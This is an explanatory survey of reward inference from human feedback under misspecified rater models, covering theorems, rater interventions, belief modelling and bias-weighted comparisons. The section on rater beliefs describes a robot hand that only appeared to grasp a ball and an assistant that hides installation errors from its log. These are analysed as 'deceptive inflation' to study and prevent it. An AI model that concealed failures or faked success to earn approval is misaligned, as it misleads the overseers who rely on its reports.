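Every error model will be somewhat wrong, so developers need to know whether a small mistake in it can cause a large mistake in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging theorem about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a list of numbers θ, such as the weights on accuracy and politeness. The true values are θ\*, and fitting the assumed model to the data gives θ̃. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

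D(true ‖ assumed) = Σ P(true) × ln(P(true) / P(assumed))

summed over the possible actions. It is zero when the two models agree and grows when people often do things that the assumed model considers unlikely.

The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a throttle. For any dataset, any assumed model and any ε > 0, some true model of the person has a divergence below ε in every situation and yet gives

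‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² > ½ × (largest possible value of ‖θ − θ′‖²)

An arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an error in the reward that is more than half the largest possible, measured by squared distance. The proof uses a hypothetical person who is strongly drawn to actions in tiny ranges around those in the dataset. The ranges are so narrow that the person's overall behavior barely changes, but they contain every data point. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice. The proof also doesn't apply to comparisons between two outputs, because a small divergence there means that the two models give nearly the same probability of choosing each output.

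The encouraging theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ. The curve must bend downward everywhere, by at least some amount c > 0. If both models meet this condition, and a single θ fits the data best, then

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[D(true ‖ assumed)]

The first expectation is over datasets and the second is over the situations the person encounters. The fitted θ̃ is at the peak of the assumed model's curve. The curvature is at least c, so moving a distance d from the peak lowers the fit by at least (c/2)d². On average, the fit at the true values is worse than at the peak by no more than the divergence, so the average d² is at most 2/c times the divergence.

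In the running example, the flattering answer is worth 0.59 less than the correct one, but a pull of 1.0 toward agreement makes 60% of raters choose it. A model that omits this pull would predict 36% at the true rewards, a divergence of 0.12. If the log-odds of a choice stay between −2 and 2, c is 0.105 and the bound on the squared error is about 2.3. The actual squared error of 1.0 is within the bound, but the bound would have to be below 0.35 to guarantee that the correct answer stays ahead.

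More data wouldn't lower this bound. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a related bound for the Bradley-Terry model, in which extra comparisons also do not directly reduce the error from a wrong model.

### When the condition fails

In Hong and colleagues' intuitive description of the condition, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises must not become attractive again as the parameter rises further. They give an example of a small grid where ordinary, nearly optimal behavior violates this condition. Going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

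A constant bias toward agreement usually meets this condition, because it shifts the Bradley-Terry curve sideways without changing its shape. But the curve flattens as choices become nearly certain, so rewards must be bounded. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses rewards between 0 and 1, which keep the slope of the logistic curve, here equal to the curvature of the log loss, above about 0.18.

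Other plausible errors do not meet the condition. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017, the probability of choosing a much worse answer levels off near 5%, and the condition fails once that answer is worse by more than about 1.5. The condition also fails if raters favor better answers up to the limit of their understanding but reject still better ones as confusing or implausible. This kind of bias may become more common as AI systems become more capable than their raters.

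The theorem also doesn't solve the identification problem. Comparisons can't separate how much raters value agreement from how much it biases them. If developers try to learn both, the curve is flat in one direction, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that one θ fits best.

Skalse and Abate (2024) criticize this assumption in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, objecting that the earlier work leaves log-concavity mostly unexamined. They also object to measuring reward error by distance, because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but rank two options in opposite orders. Using a measure based on how a reward ranks policies, they prove that any mistake, however small, in the assumed discount rate or in how actions are assumed to change the environment can lead to a reward nearly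 unrelated to the true one. A mistake in β alone does no harm.

Hong and colleagues, by contrast, derive a bound for short-sighted people that shrinks steadily as the assumed discount rate approaches the true one. The results differ because Skalse and Abate allow rewards with large components that cancel out at one discount rate but not at another. Comparing two single answers involves no later rewards to discount, so this danger mainly concerns systems that learn from longer tasks.

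In Hong and colleagues' experiments, better models of people did lead to better inferred rewards. Ten people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate them, then blended it in varying proportions with a near-optimal player. The closer the blend was to the real players, the more accurately the researchers could use it to infer the position of the pad. But the researchers already had a model of the real players to move the blend toward. Developers improving a model of raters wouldn't know which changes would bring it closer to the real raters, and they would have to infer far more than the position of a landing pad.

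### Changing how people judge

Chan and colleagues guessed that learning a model of people's irrationality would be easier than making people rational. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people closer to the model instead. Their aim was to get people to apply the same reward in the way a given algorithm expects, rather than to cure their biases.

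Participants learned the scoring rules and then compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid, so the researchers knew the true reward. An algorithm might assume that people judge a path by the reward it collects, called its partial return, or by regret, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best available. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it may still have been a bad decision. A third option, change in expected return, counts both the reward collected and how promising the vehicle's final position is. It differs from regret only when chance affects the outcome.

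The researchers tried three interventions. In the first, they displayed each path's partial return or regret on screen, which is possible only when the reward is already known. In the second, they trained people to calculate either partial return or regret. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The display experiment had about 40 people per group, and the other two had nine or ten per group.

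| Intervention | Intended basis for judging | Shift in choices | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | Significant | Better |
| Number on screen | Regret | Significant | Better |
| Training | Partial return | Significant | Worse |
| Training | Regret | Significant | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | Significant | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | None | Better |
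| New question | Partial return | Small but significant | Better |
| New question | Regret | Not significant | Better |
| New question, game with chance | Change in expected return | Not significant | Better |
| New question, game with chance | Regret | Not significant | Mixed |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the one worse result to an ambiguity in learning rewards from partial returns. They suspect that people trained on regret were too tired to apply it in a new game, and those participants reported more trouble concentrating. In the game with chance, a question worded to make people consider change in expected return significantly moved their choices toward regret instead.

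These results are hard to carry over to chatbots. Most chatbot ratings concern a single answer, where the differences between these ways of judging largely disappear. The researchers also aimed to avoid changing the underlying reward, which made sense because they had taught it to participants. Ordinary raters bring their own values, which may not be settled. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the question. Removing the most inconsistent raters from their data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If raters form their preferences while answering, asking a different question may change those preferences as well as how raters express them.

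For sycophancy, the simplest equivalent would be to ask raters which answer is more accurate instead of which they prefer. That could help when raters recognize the correct answer but choose the kinder one, though developers would still be deciding that accuracy should matter more than kindness. It would do little when a persuasive wrong answer has fooled the raters.

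## Modeling what the rater believed the AI had done

A rater may want the right thing but reward the wrong one because they misjudge what the AI did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early test of learning from comparisons, in which people judged video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to grasp the ball. The raters approved, which trained the system to keep doing this.

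The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, a signal repair that helped raters judge depth. A rater-modeling fix would leave the video unchanged and reinterpret the approval. If developers know that the rater believed the hand was holding the ball, they can conclude that the rater values grasping, and reward actual grasping from then on.

Chatbots also do work that raters do not see. When ChatGPT searches the web, for example, users rate its answer without seeing everything it read.

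### A choice formula that includes beliefs

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. It distinguishes what happened, s, from what the rater saw of it, o. G(s) is the total reward of s according to the rater's own values. The rater cannot see s directly, so the rating depends on a belief, B(s | o), which is the probability the rater gives to s after seeing o. The belief matrix B has a row for everything the rater might see and a column for everything that might have happened. Multiplying it by G gives the total reward the rater expects:

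(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

The Bradley-Terry model then applies to these expectations:

P(rater prefers o to o′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′))))

The beliefs can be any probabilities, however poorly they fit the facts. Apart from random error, the rater chooses sensibly in light of them.

Ordinary RLHF leaves B out and treats the ratings as judgments of what happened. If the same events always look the same to the rater and comparisons are unlimited, the reward model gives each s the total reward that the rater expected on seeing it. Training then maximizes how good the system's behavior looks to the rater. On average, this would match how good the behavior is if the rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, but Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic.

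### How hiding an error comes to be rewarded

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. Installing the driver earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages, so a failed attempt leaves no trace in the log. A successful installation appears there either way. The rater dislikes hidden failures, and the paper's experiments deduct an extra point for them.

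Suppose the log mentions the driver but not CUDA. Either the assistant stopped after the driver, for a total of 1 point, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a total of −5. A rater who considers these equally likely expects −2. An openly logged failure totals −4, so the hidden failure looks 2 points better than the open one, although it is actually 1 point worse. With β = 1, this rater prefers the hidden failure 88% of the time, compared with 27% for a rater who knew what had happened.

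If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the assistant's options have these average totals:

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True total | Total as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the last option. It would select open logging if the rater's suspicion of a hidden failure rose above 5/6. At 90% suspicion, the ambiguous log looks worth −4.4, which is worse than an open failure.

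But a suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. Trying is now worth −2.5 on average, so the assistant should stop after the driver and keep its 1 point. The rater, still 90% sure that the assistant is hiding a failure, scores the resulting log −4.4. Training therefore favors trying to install CUDA and leaving any errors visible, even though the attempt will probably fail, because the log then shows that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

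Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They define both by comparison with a reference policy, here the one that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the rater overestimates the system's results by more, on average, and that the system's apparent score is higher.
- **Overjustification** means that the rater underestimates the results by less, on average, but that the system's true score is lower.

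They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan next steps. Deceptive inflation does not require intent to deceive, since its definition refers only to the rater's errors and the system's scores.

Theorem 4.5 of the paper shows that at least one of these problems must occur whenever RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly best to one that is. This follows from the definitions, because

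apparent score = true score + overestimation − underestimation

If a policy looks better than the best one but is actually worse, the rater must be overestimating it more or underestimating it less.

### What a correct belief model recovers

Now suppose the developers know B and include it in the formula. From the comparisons, they can infer B·G up to a constant, and they have to work backwards to G. By Theorem 5.2, they can recover G up to a harmless constant and an *ambiguity*, ker B ∩ im Γ. This is the set of changes to G that can be produced by assigning rewards to individual states (im Γ) and that average to zero under every belief the rater might form (ker B), so they affect no choices.

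In a second example, the ambiguity is zero. The assistant installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, the NumPy library. By default, only errors appear in the log, so a log that mentions just Python could mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the assistant never tried to install it. A verbose log would show that NumPy installed, but the rater dislikes its length. A quiet success is worth 5 points, a verbose one 4 and a failure −1.

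The rater confuses quiet success with stopping after Python, but developers can calculate the value of stopping from logs that the rater reads correctly. They add the total reward for a failed NumPy attempt after Python to the total for doing nothing, then subtract the total for a failed attempt without Python. The rewards for the failure cancel, leaving the value of stopping. Since the developers know how likely the rater thought each explanation was, they can then work out the value of a quiet success.

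The CUDA example turns out worse. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the rater considers both equally likely, a reward of 10 for each produces the same ratings as 110 for success with errors hidden and −90 for success with open logging, because both average 10. A system trained on the second pair of rewards will hide its errors. With a 50% chance of failure, this loses half a point on average if hiding a failure is 1 point worse than logging it, and 50 points if it is 100 points worse. The loss has no upper limit, even though the developers' model of the rater is perfect. Lang and colleagues also construct a case where some rewards that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than ignoring the rater's beliefs.

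In practice, developers would know the beliefs only approximately. Theorem 5.4 covers this case when the ambiguity is zero. If the error in the belief matrix has size at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

‖inferred G − true G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖true G‖ × Q

where Q depends on the belief matrix. Small errors in the beliefs therefore cause only small errors in the reward, but Q can be large when the rater gives little weight to the event that developers are trying to value.

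In the NumPy example, suppose the rater sees a log that mentions only Python and thinks there is a 10% chance that NumPy installed quietly. The log looks 0.5 points better to the rater than stopping. Developers who assume the rater's estimate is 20% will infer that quiet success is worth 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 points instead of the correct 5. Verbose success is worth 4, so they will train the assistant to produce the long logs that the rater dislikes. If the rater's estimate is 90% and the developers assume 80%, they will infer 4.5/0.8 = 5.6 points and still train the right behavior.

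The paper tests the method in four versions of these examples, using a simulated rater whose choice probabilities and beliefs the researchers knew exactly:

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's reading of the ambiguous log | Ordinary RLHF | Beliefs modeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries, with open logging | Stops (best) |
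| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Never tries | Tries, with default logging (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Tries, with verbose logging | Tries, with default logging (best) |

Modeling the beliefs led to the best behavior in three of the four cases, while ordinary RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute the success with CUDA to luck, because the ambiguity remained and the algorithm could have learned other rewards. The experiments support the mathematics but involved no human raters or language models.

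### Beliefs about features

No rater has a probability in mind for every possible sequence of events, and developers could not write down a matrix of these probabilities for a realistic task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling the rater's beliefs about features instead, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them.

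In this model, each feature has a true strength in an output and a strength that the rater believes it has. The same rewards apply to both:

true value = Σ reward of feature × true strength

rating = Σ reward of feature × believed strength

A rater can see everything the AI did and still hold a false belief about it. The rater may read every line of a program and miss a flaw, or mistake a persuasive defense of a misconception for an accurate answer.

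One of the paper's examples concerns code with four relevant features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose the rater never notices a security flaw. The ratings then contain no information about how much the rater dislikes these flaws, and a learned reward that favors security flaws fits the ratings perfectly.

Adding a single sample in which the rater notices a flaw solves the problem. Suppose the rater gives 2 points to a program that seems valid and −3 to one that seems equally valid apart from an obvious flaw. The flaw must lower the score by 5 points. If the developers know that the first program has the same kind of flaw and that the rater missed it, they can correct its score from 2 to −3.

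Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity about the value of any possible output. A model is complete if the true features of every output are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater has believed were present. Raters can misjudge many outputs under this condition, but they must notice every kind of problem that matters at least some of the time. An assumption about the rater's values can also remove ambiguity. For example, developers need ratings of four stories to learn how much a child likes four features, but three ratings are enough if they already know that the child's liking for scary stories is exactly the opposite of their liking for moral lessons.

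Developers will rarely know which features a rater has in mind. Lang and Forré therefore introduce *covering* models, whose features can differ from the rater's. A model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the true model allows. If the covering model is also complete, any rewards that fit the ratings in that model give the correct values for all outputs.

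The paper's example is a hand that moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The rater sees the grid from one side and does not care about its orientation. A model that treats every orientation as a separate state still covers the rater's model, and it is complete if it gives mirror images the same reward and rewards nothing except pressing. Without the mirror-image rule, the model could add a point for pressing in one position and subtract a point for pressing in its mirror image. The ratings would stay the same because the rater cannot tell the two positions apart.

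The drawback of this flexibility is that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true model of the rater's beliefs, so it cannot be complete if the true model is ambiguous.

### Building a belief model from a foundation model

Lang and Forré suggest using a foundation model's internal activations as the features. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Earlier research has found that linear formulas can extract many human concepts from such activations. If linear formulas can extract all the concepts a rater uses, developers do not need to list those concepts or find the formulas.

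The proposal has three steps:

1. Developers run a version of the model that shares the rater's blind spots on whatever the rater saw, and record its activations.
2. They fit a linear formula that predicts the ratings from these activations.
3. They apply the same formula to the activations of the unrestricted model when it processes the full record of what happened. The result is the corrected reward.

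The first step is the hardest. If the rater is only missing information, the same model can serve both purposes, because it will lack that information too when given only what the rater saw. The only difference from ordinary RLHF is then that the reward model is given only the rater's view while it learns from the ratings. In the robot-hand example, the reward model would learn from the same misleading video as the raters and later score a complete record of the hand's position.

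A capable model might also detect things that the rater could see but missed. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to "think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version from its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model can imitate a person's mistakes in its answers while its activations still distinguish true statements from false ones. If its activations register a security flaw that the rater overlooked, the formula will learn from the high rating to treat flaws as harmless.

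The main theory also assumes that raters give numerical scores. If they make comparisons instead, these determine the scores only up to a constant. A correct result is then guaranteed only if the feature strengths always add up to the same total, which is generally not true of the activations of foundation models.

Lang and Forré did not test the proposal. They recommended trying it first with simulated raters whose beliefs are known, then comparing it with ordinary RLHF on tasks where raters see only part of what happens. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of it. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* analyzes a related problem in which the learning system, rather than the rater, has incomplete information.

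### What developers would still have to know

Both belief models assume that raters choose sensibly given what they believe. In the running example, the raters' votes put the wrong but agreeable answer 0.41 points ahead. A belief model can explain this gap by assuming that raters care only about accuracy, value a correct answer at 1 point, and think the agreeable answer is 41 percentage points more likely to be correct. But raters who know the answer is wrong and choose it out of kindness could produce the same votes. A belief model that correctly described what these raters know would count their kindness as one of their values and train the system to agree.

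Developers can partly distinguish these explanations by asking raters whether they thought the AI's answer was correct, provided the raters reply honestly. This makes false beliefs easier to investigate than other biases. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the belief model is part of the planner, so developers still have to supply it.

Modeling the raters also requires knowing what they believe, and these beliefs may concern more than what the AI did. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers people who are wrong about how their environment works. A system that assumes they understand the environment correctly, as it does, will mistake their false beliefs for goals. In one example, it learns to reward moving left from the leftmost square of a grid, although this move achieves nothing and incurs a penalty.

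Raters also have beliefs about what an AI is capable of. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a simulated self-driving car driving safely and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared clips of faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal. Participants who had seen the crash favored caution more often than those who had seen safe driving. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015), with 46 people in each group. Neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. The analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence.

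If one video can change ratings, a belief model may become outdated as raters see more of a system or as training changes how it behaves. Dandekar and colleagues recommend keeping raters' beliefs accurate by regularly showing them representative examples of the system's current behavior.

If developers know both what happened and what the rater believed when giving a particular rating, they could often just show the rater the missing evidence. Modeling raters' beliefs would save work if carefully checking a small sample of outputs revealed mistakes that raters also make on other outputs. But Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of the rater can be worse than none.

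## Giving less weight to comparisons that look biased

Horter and colleagues use a language model to estimate how likely it is that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. When they train the reward model, they give less weight to the choices that seem more likely to be biased. Developers don't have to know what the rater got wrong, as they would to correct the rating with a belief model.

The first example is the Linda problem, published in 1983 by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If raters compared two chatbot answers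 to this question, many would probably prefer the wrong one.

### A separate β for each comparison

The usual formula has one rationality parameter for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues calculate one for each:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

D is the detector's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the choice reflects a bias. θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how steeply β falls around that point. On the larger of the two datasets, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, which makes the formula almost an on-off switch, with β falling from about 0.9 at a D of 0.33 to about 0.1 at a D of 0.47.

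The reward model then adjusts its scores to make the following loss as small as possible, summed over all comparisons:

ln(1 + e^(−β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

Suppose four raters compare two answers to the Linda question and three of them choose the wrong one. At the start of training, the reward model scores both answers equally, and each comparison pushes the scores apart in proportion to its β. If every β is 1, the pushes total 3 toward the wrong answer and 1 toward the right one. If the three biased choices have a β of 0.1 and the correct choice has a β of 0.9, the totals are 0.3 and 0.9, so the first training step favors the right answer. Training on these four labels alone would eventually put the right answer 1.68 ahead, compared with 1.10 behind under equal weights.

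Only the ratio between the weights affects which answer wins. If there are three biased labels for each sound one, the sound label's β must be more than three times that of each biased label for the sound answer to win. Lowering β equally for all raters doesn't change the winner. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters preferred a flattering answer, a β of 0.1 would only widen the fitted gap from 0.41 to 4.1.

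Moving β toward zero reduces a label's weight but never reverses the label, so the method still needs some correct labels. If a persuasive wrong answer fools every rater, the reward model can learn the right answer only from similar questions that raters judged more accurately. Some methods that set β for each rater go further. For example, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) allow negative weights, which reverse the labels of a rater who is consistently wrong.

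D depends on both the question and the answer the rater chose. A rater with statistical training who answers the Linda question correctly keeps a high β, even though the question tends to produce biased answers. Horter and colleagues consider such choices especially valuable. Conversely, a question that looks harmless can still get a biased response, as when a doctor sees a patient with chest pain and considers only the asthma already noted on the chart.

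### Tests with simulated raters

Horter and colleagues built their comparisons from two sets of questions that other researchers had written to test language models for cognitive biases. The smaller set, from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases. A psychologist developed the questions, which come with an answer key. The larger set, from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), has 30,000 tests of 30 biases, all involving management decisions. Malberg and colleagues ask people not to train models on these tests, but gave permission in this case. Horter and colleagues left out the tests of stereotyping, which they class as a social bias.

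The researchers paired each question with a sound answer and a biased one. They simulated the ratings rather than collecting them from people, with three labels favoring the biased answer and one favoring the sound answer on every question. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small open language model, and tested the fine-tuned model on questions held out from training.

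On the larger dataset, the model fine-tuned with this method chose the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the untuned model and about 1.8% for models trained with a fixed β. A quarter of the labels favored the sound answer, but the reward model favored the majority's choice, and optimization amplified that preference until the fixed-β models almost never chose the sound answer. On the smaller dataset, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for fixed β. Its 8.3-point lead over the untuned model was not statistically significant, with only 21 questions in the test.

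The untuned model is a weak baseline on the larger dataset, since picking A or B at random would score about 50%. The accuracy of a second small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 45.8% to 60.0%. Training on the smaller dataset also raised accuracy on the larger dataset's anchoring questions, though only from 37.7% to 44.3%. Fine-tuning did little or no damage elsewhere. The score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, changed by half a point, which was not significant.

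The researchers also varied the proportion of biased labels in the larger dataset:

| Sound labels to biased labels | Accuracy with β = 1 | Accuracy with β set per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the top row, each answer has one label, so the ratings contain no information about which answer is right, and ordinary training performs no better than chance. The 82.7% must therefore come from the detector, which picked out the more biased answer in 82.2% of held-out pairs. In the other rows, the detector has to separate the two answers more widely to outweigh the extra biased labels, and accuracy falls.

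The experiment doesn't show that the method learns anything from the ratings that the detector couldn't have supplied alone. Horter and colleagues compared it with fixed values of β and with random values assigned to each question. Both give the sound and biased labels on a question the same weight, so whichever kind was more common was bound to prevail. A harder test would compare the method with training directly on the detector's choices and ignoring the ratings. With real raters, who know things the detector doesn't, combining the ratings with the detector could well work better than using either alone.

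### Hard questions and bad choices

An earlier method assumes less about what the detector can recognize. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) note that reward models often give too much weight to length or agreement with the user and too little to factual accuracy. They blame unreliable ratings, which can result from gaps in knowledge and limited resources as well as cognitive biases. Their version of the Bradley-Terry model accounts for how well a rater's choice is expected to match the rater's real values. According to Horter and colleagues, this kind of method estimates the difficulty of the rating task from a model's prediction or from signals such as clicks and time spent. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods.

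Horter and colleagues object that weighting by difficulty discounts good choices on hard questions along with bad ones. They tested a version of their formula in which β depended only on how likely the question was to induce a bias. On the smaller dataset, this version scored 9.4%, about the same as a fixed β, while the version based on the rater's choice scored 54.6%.

That result follows from the design of the test. If all four labels on a question have the same weight, the three biased ones outweigh the fourth, whatever that weight is. Every question was also a trap question, so the reward model had no easy questions to learn from.

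Ordinary ratings are more mixed. Suppose raters choose the accurate answer on easy questions but the longer answer on hard ones. If the hard questions were given less weight, the reward model could learn from the easy ones that accuracy matters more than length, and apply this to the hard questions too. Nobody would have to identify which ratings on the hard questions were mistaken. The approach would fail if there were no easy questions about the same kind of quality, or if raters were confidently wrong on questions that seemed easy.

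### What the detector can recognize

For the smaller dataset, Horter and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.2 as the detector, and it gave the biased answer the higher score in 98.0% of pairs. For the larger dataset, they used a version of Mistral-7B, which was much less consistent. In the 21 types of bias where its accuracy was above 85%, the method gained more than 80 points over fixed β. In the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the method gained at most one point.

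Horter and colleagues find it encouraging that a useless detector did not make results worse. But the models trained with fixed β chose the sound answer less than 2% of the time, so they could hardly have done worse. If most raters had been right, a detector that mistakenly flagged correct choices could have turned a correct majority into a minority.

They also added random noise to the detector's scores, lowering its accuracy from 83% to 57%. The weights favored the sound label when the detector was right and the biased label when it was wrong. On average, the first effect was still larger, but the ratio between the two fell from 1.84 to 1.12. They calculated this from the weights alone, without training new models. The test also covers only random errors. If a detector always mistook bluntness for bias, for example, the reward model would learn that error, just as it learns raters' systematic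 errors.

A shared blind spot is plausible because language models have many of the same biases as people. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found that using a model with more than 32 billion parameters reduced bias in only 39.5% of cases.

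A model can still recognize a bias that affects its own answers. On Zhong and colleagues' questions, GPT-4 was right 33.2% of the time when simply asked to choose an answer. Its accuracy rose to 68.3% when prompted to define cognitive bias and look for examples in its decision, and to 79.0% when the prompt named the specific bias. Ordinary ratings don't come with the bias named, and when GPT-4o had to find it unaided, it identified the exact bias in 65% of the questions and a related category in another 15%. The 98.0% for ChatGPT 5.2 is much higher, but picking the more biased of two answers is an easier task, especially when one of them was chosen to illustrate a bias.

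The identification problem also applies to the detector's own judgments. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a language model's comparisons alone are not enough to separate an answer's quality from the model's preferences about presentation. Among 15 models, the cheap ones strongly preferred long answers, while the most capable ones did not show this preference. The paper therefore recommends using a few trusted labels to test each judge on each task. It also suggests that developers who control how the answers are presented design the comparisons so that presentation varies independently of quality.

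Developers could also weight labels without using a language model to detect bias. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) uses statistics to estimate the raters' reliability and a confidence weight for each label. This avoids adding a language model's biases, but a purely statistical method has no outside evidence about which labels are right. If three quarters of raters share a bias, the method will probably treat the unbiased minority as unreliable.

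### Where the standard of correctness comes from

Horter and colleagues used correct answers to construct the pairs, measure success, and tune θ and k on validation data to separate sound choices from biased ones, but not to train their detector. On the larger dataset, they also used 20 labeled examples of each bias, or 580 in all, to find the types for which the detector's scores tended to run in the wrong direction, and reversed the scores for those types. That step requires knowing which bias each question tests, which the dataset records but a collection of ordinary chatbot ratings would not.

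These choices supply the normative assumptions that the ratings lack. For the Linda problem, those assumptions are easy to accept because the sound answer follows from the rules of probability. The larger dataset has no comparable answer key. Horter and colleagues treated the least biased option as correct, using a formula from Malberg and colleagues that compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. In one test, a marketing manager decides how much of a budget to spend promoting a new service, and one version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. An answer that moves toward 87% shows anchoring, but no particular share of the budget is correct.

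The test of loss aversion is more questionable. It offers a choice between a sure gain and a gamble with an even chance of losing that amount or winning more than twice as much. Consistently preferring the sure gain counts as bias. Suppose the sure gain is $100. If the gamble pays $400 or loses $100, it is worth $150 on average, and someone who takes the $100 may simply dislike risk. If it pays $250 or loses $100, it is worth only $75 on average. Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as more profitable on average, but that is true only if the prize is more than three times the sure gain. As they describe it, the test can count the safer and more profitable choice as a bias.

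Applying the method to sycophancy would require a similar judgment about every agreeable answer. In the example where 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, the correct answer wins if the labels favoring it get more than one and a half times the weight of the others. A detector could achieve that by treating all agreement with the user as suspicious. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that much of the raters' preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so such a detector would also discount many sound choices. To avoid this, it would have to determine whether the user's claim is true, and developers could then use that result to label the answers directly.

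### The paternalism objection

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a "risk of paternalism" in letting a language model overrule what people said they preferred. They assume that people have true preferences that a bias can obscure, and they aim to learn what a person would have chosen without that bias. In support, they cite their earlier finding that people sometimes want a machine to follow the intention behind an instruction instead of its literal wording.

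Their main reply is that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts help people decide quickly, but a language model does not have the same limits on time and attention. Training a model to reproduce these shortcuts could also harm users, who may accept its answers without questioning them much.

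This defense works well for errors of logic but less well for the other biases on the list. Zhong and colleagues, whose questions Horter and colleagues used, dispute that every bias should be removed and argue that some shortcuts improve decisions. Experiments on groups also can't show why a particular rater made a particular choice. Someone who takes "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is no longer an activist has understood the question differently and hasn't necessarily made an error about probability. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem in chatbot ratings, where "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A rater who uses the second meaning will consistently prefer kinder answers. Developers who wanted the first meaning should rewrite the instructions, because giving that rater's comparisons less weight would treat a difference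 in interpretation as irrationality.

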